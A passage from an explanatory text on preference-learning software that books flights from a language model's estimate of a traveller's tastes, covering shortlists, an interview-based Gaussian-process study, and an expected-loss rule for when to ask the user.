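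The software can leave the order among the best few flights to the traveller. In the first example, with 100 options and equal spreads, booking the top-scoring flight gives a true utility of about 1.77. If the software shows her the top five and she picks the best, she gets about 2.3, close to the 2.51 of the best flight on the whole list. Five flights are few enough to read properly, and her choice removes most of the harm from independent errors.

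A shortlist helps less when the stand-in's errors favour one kind of option. If the stand-in overrated 20 of the 100 flights by 3, those 20 would usually fill all five places on the shortlist. The best of those 20 has a true utility of about 1.9 on average. The software should therefore build the shortlist from several kinds of flight, even if one kind has all the highest scores.

### Using an interview as a starting belief

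Eichelbeck and colleagues tested a system in which the user's own choices can correct a starting estimate from a language model. Like LILO, it learns from comparisons between homes with a Gaussian process, but the user makes the comparisons. The language model first interviews the user and ranks features, such as rent and floor area, by their importance to the user. The software then draws a random weight for each feature, with a wider spread for features that rank higher or vary more in the data. It uses these weights to make five artificial comparisons, fits the Gaussian process to them, and updates it with 25 comparisons by the user.

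The researchers compared this with two other starting points, using listings from Madrid and a language model playing four kinds of home-seeker. Guessing would order 50% of pairs correctly.

| Source of the five starting comparisons | Pairs in the right order at the end |
|---|---|
| Weights the model set directly after the interview | 48.8% |
| The same preset weights for every user | 60.5% |
| Random weights based on the model's ranking of features | 61.3% |

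Using the model's weights directly worked badly, and 25 comparisons by the user didn't fix the problem. Eichelbeck and colleagues attribute this to a confident but wrong starting estimate. The interview's advantage over preset weights is much less certain, because each figure has a margin of error of 2.4 points. The researchers suspect that the preset weights did well because they suited most of the four home-seekers, and they might not suit a wider range of people.

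The result is also a little puzzling, because every random weight in the published formula has an average of zero. A high rank therefore makes a feature matter more but does not determine whether the user wants more or less of it, and the five artificial comparisons could start by favouring high rents. That makes it harder to credit the gain to what the model learned in the interview. The experiment is better evidence against trusting a model's exact weights than for this particular replacement, and nobody has yet repeated it with real home-seekers.

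The general approach still makes sense for the traveller. The software can start with the stand-in's ranking, treat it as uncertain, and give each of her choices more weight than a single answer from the model. If she rejects three non-stop flights in a row, the software should lower the probability it assigns to her wanting non-stop flights, even if the model inferred from her two sentences that she does.

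### When to ask

All these remedies take up some of the person's time, so the software needs a rule for when a question is worth asking. Suppose the stand-in predicts that the traveller prefers flight B to flight A, with a calibrated confidence of 70%, and that booking the wrong one would cost her $100 in utility. Without asking, the software books B and the expected loss is 0.3 × $100 = $30. If her answer would settle the matter, the loss falls to zero. The question is therefore worth up to $30, or in general

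(1 − q) · L

where q is the calibrated confidence and L is the loss from a wrong choice.

| Calibrated confidence | Wrong choice costs $10 | Wrong choice costs $100 | Wrong choice costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $0.50 | $5 | $50 |
| 70% | $3 | $30 | $300 |
| 50% | $5 | $50 | $500 |

If her time is worth $30 an hour, a one-minute question costs her 50 cents, and the interruption is annoying too. Asking is justified for almost any real doubt about a $100 difference, but not for a choice made with 95% confidence when $10 is at stake. With $1,000 at stake (the last column), even 95% confidence leaves an expected loss of $50, which supports Bansal and colleagues' recommendation to keep people involved in high-stakes transactions.

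The two mistakes may have different costs. Suppose booking B when she prefers A costs $100, but booking A when she prefers B costs only $20. If the software is 70% confident that she prefers B, the expected loss is 0.3 × $100 = $30 from booking B and 0.7 × $20 = $14 from booking A. Without asking her, it should book A, even though she probably prefers B. Asking her first is worth at most $14.

She may also answer wrongly because she is tired or the question is confusing. If her answer is right only 90% of the time, following it leaves an expected loss of $10, so the question is worth $20. If her answer is right less than 70% of the time, it shouldn't change the booking, and the question is worth nothing for this decision. But some answers help with more than one decision. Learning that she never minds which airline she flies with might save $3 on each of ten later bookings, so it can be worth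 asking even when today's choice is easy.

The rule depends on the stand-in's confidence being accurate. If the stand-in reports 95% confidence but is correct only 70% of the time, the software will value a question worth $30 at only $5 and may not ask it. This is most likely to happen with the finalists in a search, because the software chose them for their high scores and some of those scores are high by mistake. If a developer calibrates the confidence on random pairs of flights, the software will therefore tend to ask too rarely about the last few. The traveller's choices between earlier finalists are a better basis for calibration.
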